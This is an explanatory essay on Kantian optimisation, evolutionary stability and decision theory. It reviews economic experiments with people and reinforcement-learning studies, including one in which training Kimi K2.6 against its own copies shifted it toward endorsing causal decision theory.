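### Letting the way of optimising evolve

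Curry and Roemer (2012), in *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization*, observed that economists usually let preferences evolve and hold the way of optimising fixed. They instead made everyone selfish and let the way of optimising evolve. Some players in their model are Nash players, who do the best they can given what others do, and some are Kantians. A Kantian asks whether she would like everybody to multiply their action by the same factor. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the action is a probability of cooperating. Players are in a "multiplicative Kantian equilibrium" if nobody would prefer that everybody multiply their action by a factor other than 1.

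Two Kantians always cooperate in the donation game, but not in every version of the prisoner's dilemma. If mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 4 while the lone cooperator gets −1, each Kantian cooperates with probability 3/4. They average 1.125 each, slightly more than the 1 they would get by always cooperating, because their combined payoff is higher when only one defects (3) than when both cooperate (2).

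Curry and Roemer match players at random in a large population, and more successful types multiply. When players can see each other's type, a Kantian who meets a Nash player behaves as a Nash player would. In the donation game, two Kantians earn 2 each, and players in any other pairing earn nothing. Kantians therefore do better however rare they are, and Nash players disappear.

When types are hidden, a Kantian thinks her partner is a Nash player with probability ν (nu), the proportion of Nash players in the population. Otherwise, she expects her partner to be a Kantian who will do as she does. Cooperating is worth 2(1 − ν) − ν = 2 − 3ν to her, so she cooperates while fewer than two thirds of the population are Nash players. An evidential reasoner with κ = 1 − ν who expects everyone else to defect would make the same calculation. But a Nash player earns 3(1 − ν), always 1 more than a cooperating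 Kantian.

Curry and Roemer conclude that Nash players drive the Kantians to extinction unless the Kantians behave exactly as they do. This exception occurs in the donation game once Nash players make up more than two thirds of the population. The Kantians then defect as well, and both types earn nothing, so selection stops. Up to a third of the population keeps the Kantian decision rule but never cooperates.

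Their second example is a random dictator game, in which a coin toss decides which of two players divides a sum of money. Suppose each player's utility is twice the square root of her share. Two Kantians always split the money equally and get a utility of 1.41 each, while two Nash players keep everything when they win the toss and average 1, so Kantians again take over when types are visible. If types are hidden and half the population are Nash players, a Kantian dictator keeps 80%. Kantians then average about 1.12 and Nash players about 1.22, so selection favours the Nash players.

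Curry and Roemer classify models by whether people are selfish or altruistic and whether they optimise as Nash players or Kantians. Much recent work is on altruistic Nash players, while theirs is on selfish Kantians. Perplexed and Barta disagreed about which better describes people, but Curry and Roemer do not model a population containing both types.

Suppose altruists and Kantians share a population and can see each other's type. The altruists give half weight to the payoffs of other altruists and no weight to anyone else's, while the Kantians cooperate only with other Kantians. Each group then earns 2 from its own members and nothing from the other group's. If 60% are Kantians, they average 1.2 and the altruists 0.8, so the Kantians take over. With the proportions reversed, the altruists take over. If both groups are willing to cooperate with any reliable cooperator, everyone earns 2 and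 selection favours neither. The result depends on which group was more common at the start and which types each group will cooperate with, not on the merits of values or decision rules.

### Changing the scale

A Kantian player's best act can depend on the scale used to measure it, while a Nash player's does not. A Kantian asks questions like "What if we all doubled our contribution?", and the answer depends on where zero is, just as it does when doubling a temperature. Doubling 10°C gives 20°C, but doubling the same temperature in Fahrenheit takes it from 50°F to 100°F, which is about 38°C. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Strategy Rescaling and the Stability of Kantian Optimization*, call this property strategic non-equivalence and use it to protect Kantians from free riders.

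For example, suppose two people contribute to a shared project. Each gets twice the total contribution, minus half the square of her own contribution. A Nash player contributes 2 whatever her partner does.

| Pair | Kantian measures from zero | Kantian measures from 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two Kantians | 8 each | 8 each |
| Kantian with Nash player | Kantian 5.24, Nash player 8.47 | 6 each |
| Two Nash players | 6 each | 6 each |

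If the Kantian measures contributions from zero, she contributes about 3.24 when she meets a Nash player, who takes advantage of her. The Nash player earns more than a Kantian would against either kind of partner, so Kantians die out. If she instead counts only what each person contributes above 2, the selfish level, the Nash player's contribution on this scale is zero, and multiplying it by any factor leaves it at zero. The Kantian then gains nothing by contributing more, so she also contributes 2. Two Kantians can still agree to contribute 4 each.

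With the new scale, a Kantian never earns less than a Nash player and earns more whenever she meets another Kantian. Sloev and Lianos conclude that Kantian optimisation is evolutionarily stable, and that players who could choose how to optimise would all choose it.

Curry and Roemer's result for hidden types still holds. A Kantian on the new scale contributes 4 with a fellow Kantian and 2 with a Nash player, so she has to know or find out which type her partner is. If she cannot, she and the Nash player face the same mixture of partners, and the Nash player earns at least as much.

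The new scale also makes the Kantian's rule longer, because she has to work out what selfish players would contribute before she can use it. In *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026), the outcomes of Kantian optimisation also depend critically on how the available actions are described. A complete description of a Kantian must therefore include her scale, although Roemer's rule seemed not to need one.

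Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Moral Geometry*, consider a Kantian who publicly and irreversibly chooses a scale before she meets a Nash player. In the fishing game, a Kantian who uses the ordinary scale ends up not fishing, and her selfish neighbour catches 36. With a better scale she can get as close as she likes to the 16 that selfish fishers catch, but never above it. In a model of two firms setting prices, the ordinary scale gives her a profit of 42.9, below the usual 44.4. A well-chosen scale raises it to about 44.6, which is what she would earn if she could set her price first and let the other firm respond.

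Unlike *homo moralis*, this Kantian keeps selfish preferences, and her morality lies in how she compares actions. But her scale changes how the other player responds, much as a visible bias does in Heifetz and colleagues' model. In the fishing game, the bias can increase a fisher's catch more than the scale can. A fisher who visibly overrates fishing by 3 per unit chooses an effort of 6, her selfish neighbour cuts his to 3, and she catches 18. If others can see both values and scales, selection among fishers could therefore favour an added value.

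### Mimics

Agents can gain by faking a visible type. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) describes the standard objection, which it credits to Samuelson, that a mimic can signal that she likes to cooperate and then defect against cooperators. Suppose people in the donation game cooperate only with those who show a certain sign. Honest cooperators earn 2 from one another, but a rare mimic earns 3 because she receives help without giving any, so mimics spread until the sign is worthless.

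Curry and Roemer accept this objection. They think such a signal, which the economist Arthur Robson had called a "secret handshake", could help Kantians only until a Nash player learned it. They see more hope among humans, who can punish each other. Someone who has given and received the Kantian signal cannot excuse her defection by claiming she thought her partner was a Nash player.

Another answer, from the economist Robert Frank in 1988, is that emotions can commit a person to acts against her interest, and that she benefits when others can recognise the emotion. A mimic has to produce the outward signs of guilt or affection without the feeling, which is difficult or lowers her payoff. In the donation game, a mimic gains 1 more from each cooperator than an honest player does, so mimicry is a disadvantage if faking lowers her payoff by more than 1 each time.

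Heifetz and colleagues report that biases survive even in a version of their model where anyone can send a false signal. In that version, a false signal reduces the sender's fitness by an amount that rises with the square of its distance from the truth.

Observers don't need to catch every mimic. If cooperators recognise a mimic with probability *d* and then refuse to cooperate, a rare mimic averages 3(1 − *d*), which is less than the cooperators' 2 once *d* exceeds 1/3. Similarly, with the figures in Yudkowsky and Soares's hitchhiker problem, a policy of paying is better even if the driver is right only just over 50% of the time.

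Selection may also make the mimics more convincing. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* lets the ability to read other people's preferences and the ability to fake one's own evolve alongside the preferences. Frank's answer therefore depends on how hard it is for a mutation to produce the signs of an emotion without the emotion.

If the signs remain linked to feelings, they may help added values more than decision rules. A traveller who would pay only because he had calculated that paying is the best policy would be just as reliable as one who felt guilty about breaking promises. But a driver who looks for signs of feeling might leave the first traveller in the desert. That traveller would need another visible sign of how he reasons. Curry and Roemer assume in their model that such signs exist, but do not explain what they are.

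### The policy one would have chosen beforehand

Some people who discuss decision theory online argue that evolution favours functional or updateless decision theory. In their view, selection rewards the best policy over a lifetime rather than the best act in each situation. They claim only that selection pushes people to act as if they compared policies, not that people consciously do so.

The main example is revenge. Suppose a thief can steal a goat worth 10 from a farmer. If the farmer took revenge, he would lose another 5 and the thief would lose 20, but the farmer would not get the goat back. A selfish causal reasoner with no reputation to protect would therefore do nothing once the goat was gone. But if thieves can tell which farmers would take revenge, they steal only from the others, so a farmer with a policy of revenge avoids the loss of 10.

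The result changes if thieves cannot tell farmers apart. While vengeful farmers are rare, thieves rob everyone, so a vengeful farmer loses 15 and a peaceful one loses 10. If vengeful farmers are common enough to deter all theft, peaceful farmers are equally protected. A farmer who could commit at birth to an undetectable policy would not choose revenge. So even if selection favours the policy one would have chosen beforehand, that policy departs from causal decision theory only when other people respond to it or when similar people tend to meet.

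One objection is that two organisms might reason identically but have completely different genes. A functional reasoner would treat their choices as one, whereas selection favours a gene for cooperating only if the benefits go to other carriers of that gene. A defender of the view replied that selection favours the policy an agent would have wanted to commit to at the time of its last mutation. He then doubted this reply, since relatives probably cooperate because they share goals rather than because their decisions are correlated.

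He also thought that people take revenge because they get angry, not because they think about what would have happened under another policy. Perplexed could accept this account without changing anything, because a farmer who wants the thief to suffer and reasons causally will chase him, just as a farmer who reasons about policies would.

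## What evidence tells the two apart in people and in trained AI systems?

A farmer who chases a thief out of anger looks the same as one who does it as a matter of policy. An observer can tell them apart only in a situation where they would act differently.

### Tests that could work

Suppose an experimenter pairs people for the donation game using a questionnaire that predicts their choices, so that a player's correlation κ with her partner is 1/2, and tells the players this. A selfish evidential reasoner donates, because κ is above the threshold of 1/3. If the experimenter then announces that he will pair people at random, κ falls to about zero and the evidential reasoner stops donating. An altruist who gives half weight to her partner's payoff keeps donating, as does *homo moralis* with a fixed degree of morality of 1/2.

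An altruist might also stop paying when the pairing becomes random, because people may care more about partners who resemble them. The experimenter could keep the same partner but replace the partner's choice with a coin toss half the time. That halves κ to 1/4 without changing who benefits, so the evidential reasoner stops paying and the altruist continues. But *homo moralis* also stops, because her partner's cooperation would bring her only half as much even if he did as she does. An experimenter would therefore need both the random-pairing and coin-toss versions.

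Another test is to offer the agent a chance to benefit someone who never helped her. The table shows who would give up 1 so that the other person gets 3 in four situations. The altruist again gives half weight to the other person's payoff.

| Agent | Partner with κ = 1/2 | Partner drawn at random | Rescuer who predicted payment | Stranger who never helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish causal reasoner | No | No | No | No |
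| Selfish evidential reasoner | Yes | No | No | No |
| Selfish policy-level reasoner | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Causal altruist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Causal reasoner who hates breaking promises | No | No | Only if she promised | No |

Each of the five agents has a different pattern across the four columns, provided that the rescue is presented both with and without a promise. No single column separates all five.

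A commenter on Barta's post suggested the test in the last column. He imagined "Nomega", a predictor who was not in the desert and never gave anybody a ride. A selfish hitchhiker pays Omega but gives Nomega nothing. The parallel case is a parent who makes sacrifices for her children although her own parents made none for her. The commenter thought such a parent would fit theory 2a, in which parents value their children, better than theory 2b, in which they are selfish.

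Theory 2b has a possible reply in Barta's *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, where natural selection, rather than the hitchhiker's parents, plays the role of Omega. A neglected child who grows up has still passed through selection's filter, so theory 2b can expect her to care for her children like anybody else. However, everyone alive has passed through that filter, so on this reading no parent's behaviour could count against the theory. The commenter's test works only against a version of theory 2b in which parents care for their children in return for the care they received.

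### Experiments with people

Barta's post cites some psychological evidence. In a dissertation on morality, Joshua Greene reviewed experiments in which people justified a moral judgement by citing consequences that the experimenters had designed the case to rule out. The subjects kept their judgement anyway and said things like "I just know it's wrong". Greene thought they were relying too much on poor intuitions. Barta thought they might be responding to benefits that their choices do not cause, and that they could not be expected to put this into words. But someone who disvalues the act itself would also have no consequence to point to, so these experiments fit either added values or a different decision theory.

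In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, the economists Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023) tried to measure how much weight people give to what would happen if others acted as they do. They recruited 136 subjects at Tilburg University to play 18 two-player games. Six were prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first. Six were trust games, in which the first player can invest and the second can share the proceeds or keep most of them. Six were ultimatum games, in which the first player can propose an unequal split and the second can refuse it, leaving both with little.

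Each subject chose an action for every point in the game, as first and as second mover, knowing that chance would decide her role. She then estimated what other people would do. The experimenters paid her for her actions in one randomly chosen game and for the accuracy of her estimates in another.

One of their examples is a trust game that can reveal Kantian morality. If the first player doesn't invest, both get 30 points. If she invests and the second player keeps the proceeds, she gets 10 and he gets 90. If he shares, each gets R. Suppose the first player is sure that her partner would keep the proceeds, but she would share them in his place. An altruist with these beliefs ignores R when deciding whether to invest, because she doesn't expect anybody to receive it. *Homo moralis* considers R because she also considers what she would get if her partner played as she does. If she doesn't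 mind being behind, she invests at R = 50 when her degree of morality is above 1/3, and at R = 70 when it is above 1/5. A subject who starts to invest when R rises, without changing her estimate of her partner, is therefore acting on more than the outcomes she expects.

Van Leeuwen and Alger fitted a utility function with three weights, which measured dislike of having less than the other player, dislike of having more, and degree of morality. They left 24 subjects out of the main analysis because their estimated weights were implausibly large. Among the other 112, the median degree of morality was 0.10, with individual estimates from −0.16 to 0.72. When they sorted the subjects into two types, about 62% disliked both being ahead and being behind, and the rest disliked only being behind. Both types had a degree of morality of 0.10.

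A weight of 0.10 is small, and by itself would make someone cooperate in a donation game only if the benefit exceeded ten times the cost. The estimate also depends on assumptions about risk. If subjects value money logarithmically, so that each extra euro matters less than the last, the average degree of morality doubles to 0.20.

Whether this extra weight is worth including depends on the test. Adding it considerably improved the fit of the models of the whole group. For individuals, van Leeuwen and Alger used a score that penalises each additional weight, much as a two-part message does. With 18 games per person, a weight had to shorten the description of a person's choices by about 2.1 bits to be worth adding. The degree of morality met this threshold for only 21 of the 112 subjects, while the dislike of being ahead met it for 77. Pure selfishness was the best description for another 21.

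They also predicted each person's choices in one game from her choices in the other 17. A model of pure selfishness predicted 48.8% of choices correctly. Adding the two weights on inequality raised this to 55.2%, and adding Kantian morality as well raised it to 55.5%. Adding reciprocity instead of Kantian morality, meaning that people respond to whether the other player was kind, gave 59.1%. Kantian morality improved predictions substantially in some of the models that allowed for risk aversion.

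The raw choices gave little support to one plan that distinguishes *homo moralis* from an altruist. In one of the prisoner's dilemmas, the two players earn more in total if exactly one of them cooperates. As first mover, *homo moralis* with a degree of morality of 0.2 and no dislike of inequality would defect, while a strong altruist would cooperate. As second mover, both would cooperate after a defection and defect after cooperation. Only 10% of subjects said they would cooperate after a defection, and 15% after cooperation. Still, cooperating after a defection leaves a player with 10 points against the partner's 90, so a dislike of being behind could hide a Kantian motive.

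### Why these experiments leave the decision rule open

The estimates assume that people maximise expected utility given fixed beliefs about their partners. A selfish evidential reasoner maximises the same formula as *homo moralis*, with a probability in place of the moral weight. Van Leeuwen and Alger asked subjects for their beliefs because, they say, biased beliefs, such as overestimating how many others choose as one does, belong in a different part of their formula. But they asked each subject for only one estimate of her partner's behaviour, after she had made her own choice. They would also have needed to ask what she would have expected if she had chosen differently, to find out whether she treats her choice as evidence.

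Suppose a woman cooperates and says there is a 40% chance that her partner will too. She may think the chance is 40% whatever she does, or that it would have been 10% if she had defected. In the second case, κ is 0.3, and part of what looks like a moral weight could be a belief.

Asking for a complete plan also removes a difference between evidential and policy-level reasoning. In the six prisoner's dilemmas, second movers chose to cooperate 31% of the time in response to cooperation and 6% of the time in response to defection. A selfish evidential reasoner who had just seen her partner cooperate would defect. But these subjects chose their plans before seeing any move, so an evidential reasoner could treat her plan as evidence about her partner's. Experimenters could separate the two kinds of reasoning by letting second movers choose after they see the first move.

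Van Leeuwen and Alger cite a result that comes closer to separating the two. Iriberri and Rey-Biel found in 2011 that people behave less selfishly in dictator games, where one player alone decides how to divide money, if they don't yet know who will be the dictator. For an altruist who can pay 1 to give somebody 3, a coin toss for the role halves both the expected cost and the expected benefit, so her decision should stay the same. *Homo moralis* has a new reason to give, since she might be the recipient of a dictator who acts as she does. A selfish evidential reasoner has the same reason if she thinks other people's choices correlate with hers. The result suggests that a fixed concern for others doesn't fully explain the giving, but it doesn't show whether the rest comes from a value or a decision rule.

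An earlier experiment by Miettinen and colleagues (2020) had a similar limit. According to van Leeuwen and Alger, each subject played one sequential prisoner's dilemma and stated her beliefs about her opponent. The experimenters then compared six utility functions, based on outcomes, reciprocity or Kantian morality. They couldn't estimate how an individual combines these motives, because each person played only one game. The comparison also couldn't have favoured a different decision rule, because all six candidates were utility functions.

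Neither experiment varied the correlation between partners with the subjects' knowledge. Both therefore use the approach Perplexed had proposed, which is to measure values on the assumption that people reason causally.

### Learning from rewards

With a trained AI system, an experimenter can fix what the system is rewarded for and see how it learns to choose. In 2021, Bell and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that bring more reward, in environments that resemble Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave behind a second box containing $1,000.

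*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes extended environments as ones whose outputs can depend on what the agent would do if its latest observation were different. When Newcomb's problem is written this way, the best strategy is clearly to take only the closed box.

Bell and colleagues proved that a common kind of learner cannot settle on that strategy. This learner estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate, but keeps trying the others. When the reward depends on the learner's policy as well as its action, a learner that explores enough can converge only to a policy characteristic of causal decision theory.

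For example, suppose the predictor's chance of filling the closed box equals the learner's current chance of taking only that box. If that chance is 90%, taking one box earns $900,000 on average and taking both earns $901,000. The learner therefore takes both more often, and the predictor fills the box less often. By the time the learner takes one box only 5% of the time, the averages have fallen to $50,000 for one box and $51,000 for both, although a learner that always took one box would earn $1,000,000.

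The learner's values haven't changed, since it is trying to earn the same reward throughout. It also doesn't need a concept of cause and effect. It compares the average rewards for two actions, which resembles evidential reasoning, but both averages come from nearly the same policy, so they cannot show what a different policy would earn. The proof is therefore about how the learner behaves, and a program can behave like a causal reasoner without containing a causal decision rule.

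### Training Kimi against its copies

Experimenters can also ask language models for their views on decision theory, and so test whether such training changes those views as well as behaviour in the game. Oesterheld and colleagues raised this question in 2024. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, published in August 2026, tested it on Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

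The experimenters wrote 32 prompts, each describing a single game between Kimi and another instance of itself with the same prompt. Some were stories about rival shopkeepers or climbers. Others asked for a haiku or a number, which was scored by a simple property, such as whether the haiku mentioned a river. Each instance got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one cooperated, it lost 1 point, and the other gained 2 points in half of the prompts and 10 in the rest. None of the prompts used words such as "prisoner" or "cooperate", but Kimi reliably recognised the game as a prisoner's dilemma.

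For each prompt, Kimi wrote 16 answers. The experimenters gave each answer the average score it would get against the other 15, then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those that scored below it. Suppose 12 answers cooperate and four defect, and a lone defector gains 2. A cooperating answer meets 11 cooperators and four defectors and averages 7/15, or about 0.47. A defecting answer meets 12 cooperators and three defectors and averages 24/15, or 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so training makes defection more common.

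The same thing happens in any mixed group. If all 16 answers cooperate, each gets 1 and the model doesn't change. But once a few defect, training pushes the model towards every answer getting 0. As in Bell and colleagues' environments, the system learns from differences between actions under one policy, and those differences favour defection even when every answer would score higher if all cooperated.

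Training converged after 70 steps. The experimenters then asked Kimi about decision theory in general:

- In 1,000 samples, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. Its other answers mostly favoured functional or updateless decision theory, and few favoured evidential decision theory.
- On 130 benchmark questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory. Two moved the other way. The net change was about 32% of the answers that had been purely evidential.
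- Asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi said yes in 18 of 20 trials, compared with none before training.

Only three of those 24 benchmark questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Seven involved a predictor, eight involved several parties, three were about coordinating on a joint hunt and three were abstract. The shift therefore extended to problems Kimi had not trained on.

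The effect of training did not extend to every wording of the question. When the experimenters asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered no in all 20 trials, before and after training. Its written reasoning suggests that the mention of LessWrong led it to consider the arguments for cooperation, which it then agreed with.

The experimenters claim only that such an effect is possible. They chose a very simple setting to make it easy to observe, and they think developers are very unlikely to train a commercial model on games that so closely match the twin prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary multi-agent training may push towards causal reasoning much more weakly and less consistently, although models may get far more of it. Other training might also easily reverse the effect, and the experimenters have no good estimate of its size in practice.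 For comparison, they asked two other models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the correct decision theory 100 times each, and both chose functional decision theory every time.

### Did Kimi's rule change, or its values?

Kimi's defections alone don't show that its decision rule changed. An evidential reasoner might defect against a copy too, because a language model picks its words partly at random. Two instances have the same probability of cooperating, but each makes its own random draw. If Kimi thinks this probability is either 0 or 1, its choice reveals what the other instance will do, and κ is 1. If it already knows the probability exactly, its choice is no evidence of what the other instance will do, and κ is 0.

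Between these extremes, suppose Kimi considers every probability of cooperation from 0 to 1 equally likely. It should then expect the other instance to cooperate with probability 2/3 after deciding to cooperate itself, and 1/3 after deciding to defect. The difference, κ, is 1/3. When a lone defector gains 2, cooperating amounts to giving up 1 so that the other instance gains 2. An evidential reasoner does this only if κ is above 1/2, so with these beliefs it defects. Training could therefore have produced defection by changing what Kimi believes about itself.

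A policy-level reasoner might also defect some of the time. In prompts where a lone defector gains 10, the best shared policy is for every instance to cooperate with probability 9/16, which gives each about 2.5 points on average, compared with 1 if they always cooperate. Training would then reinforce the defecting answers. Where a lone defector gains only 2, the best shared policy is always to cooperate. The experimenters point out that a model that always followed this policy would produce no defections for training to reinforce.

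Kimi's written reasoning is better evidence of a changed rule. Early in training, it wrote that defection does better whatever the other instance does, but then argued that identical instances would choose alike, and cooperated. In a sample from the last step, it considered the same similarity but dismissed it, as a causal reasoner would, because its choice could not influence the other player's. The change in its general opinions also suggests a changed rule, since a model that had only stopped caring about its copies would have no reason to change its answers about predictors.

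But a model's stated reasons may differ from the process that produces its choice, and Kimi's answers about the twin prisoner's dilemma still depended on whether the question mentioned LessWrong. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that training changed which theory Kimi tends to endorse, and weaker evidence that training made Kimi apply a causal rule everywhere.

The training may have changed its values as well. The score counted only an answer's own points, so cooperating out of concern for the other instance lowered it as much as cooperating because the two would choose alike. Every prompt paired Kimi with its own copy, so we cannot tell from the results how much each motive contributed to its original cooperation. One could test this by giving the untrained and trained models the same games with a partner that chooses by tossing a coin. Cooperation that came from treating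 its own choice as evidence of the partner's should disappear, while cooperation that came from concern should remain, provided that Kimi cares about this partner as much as about its copy.
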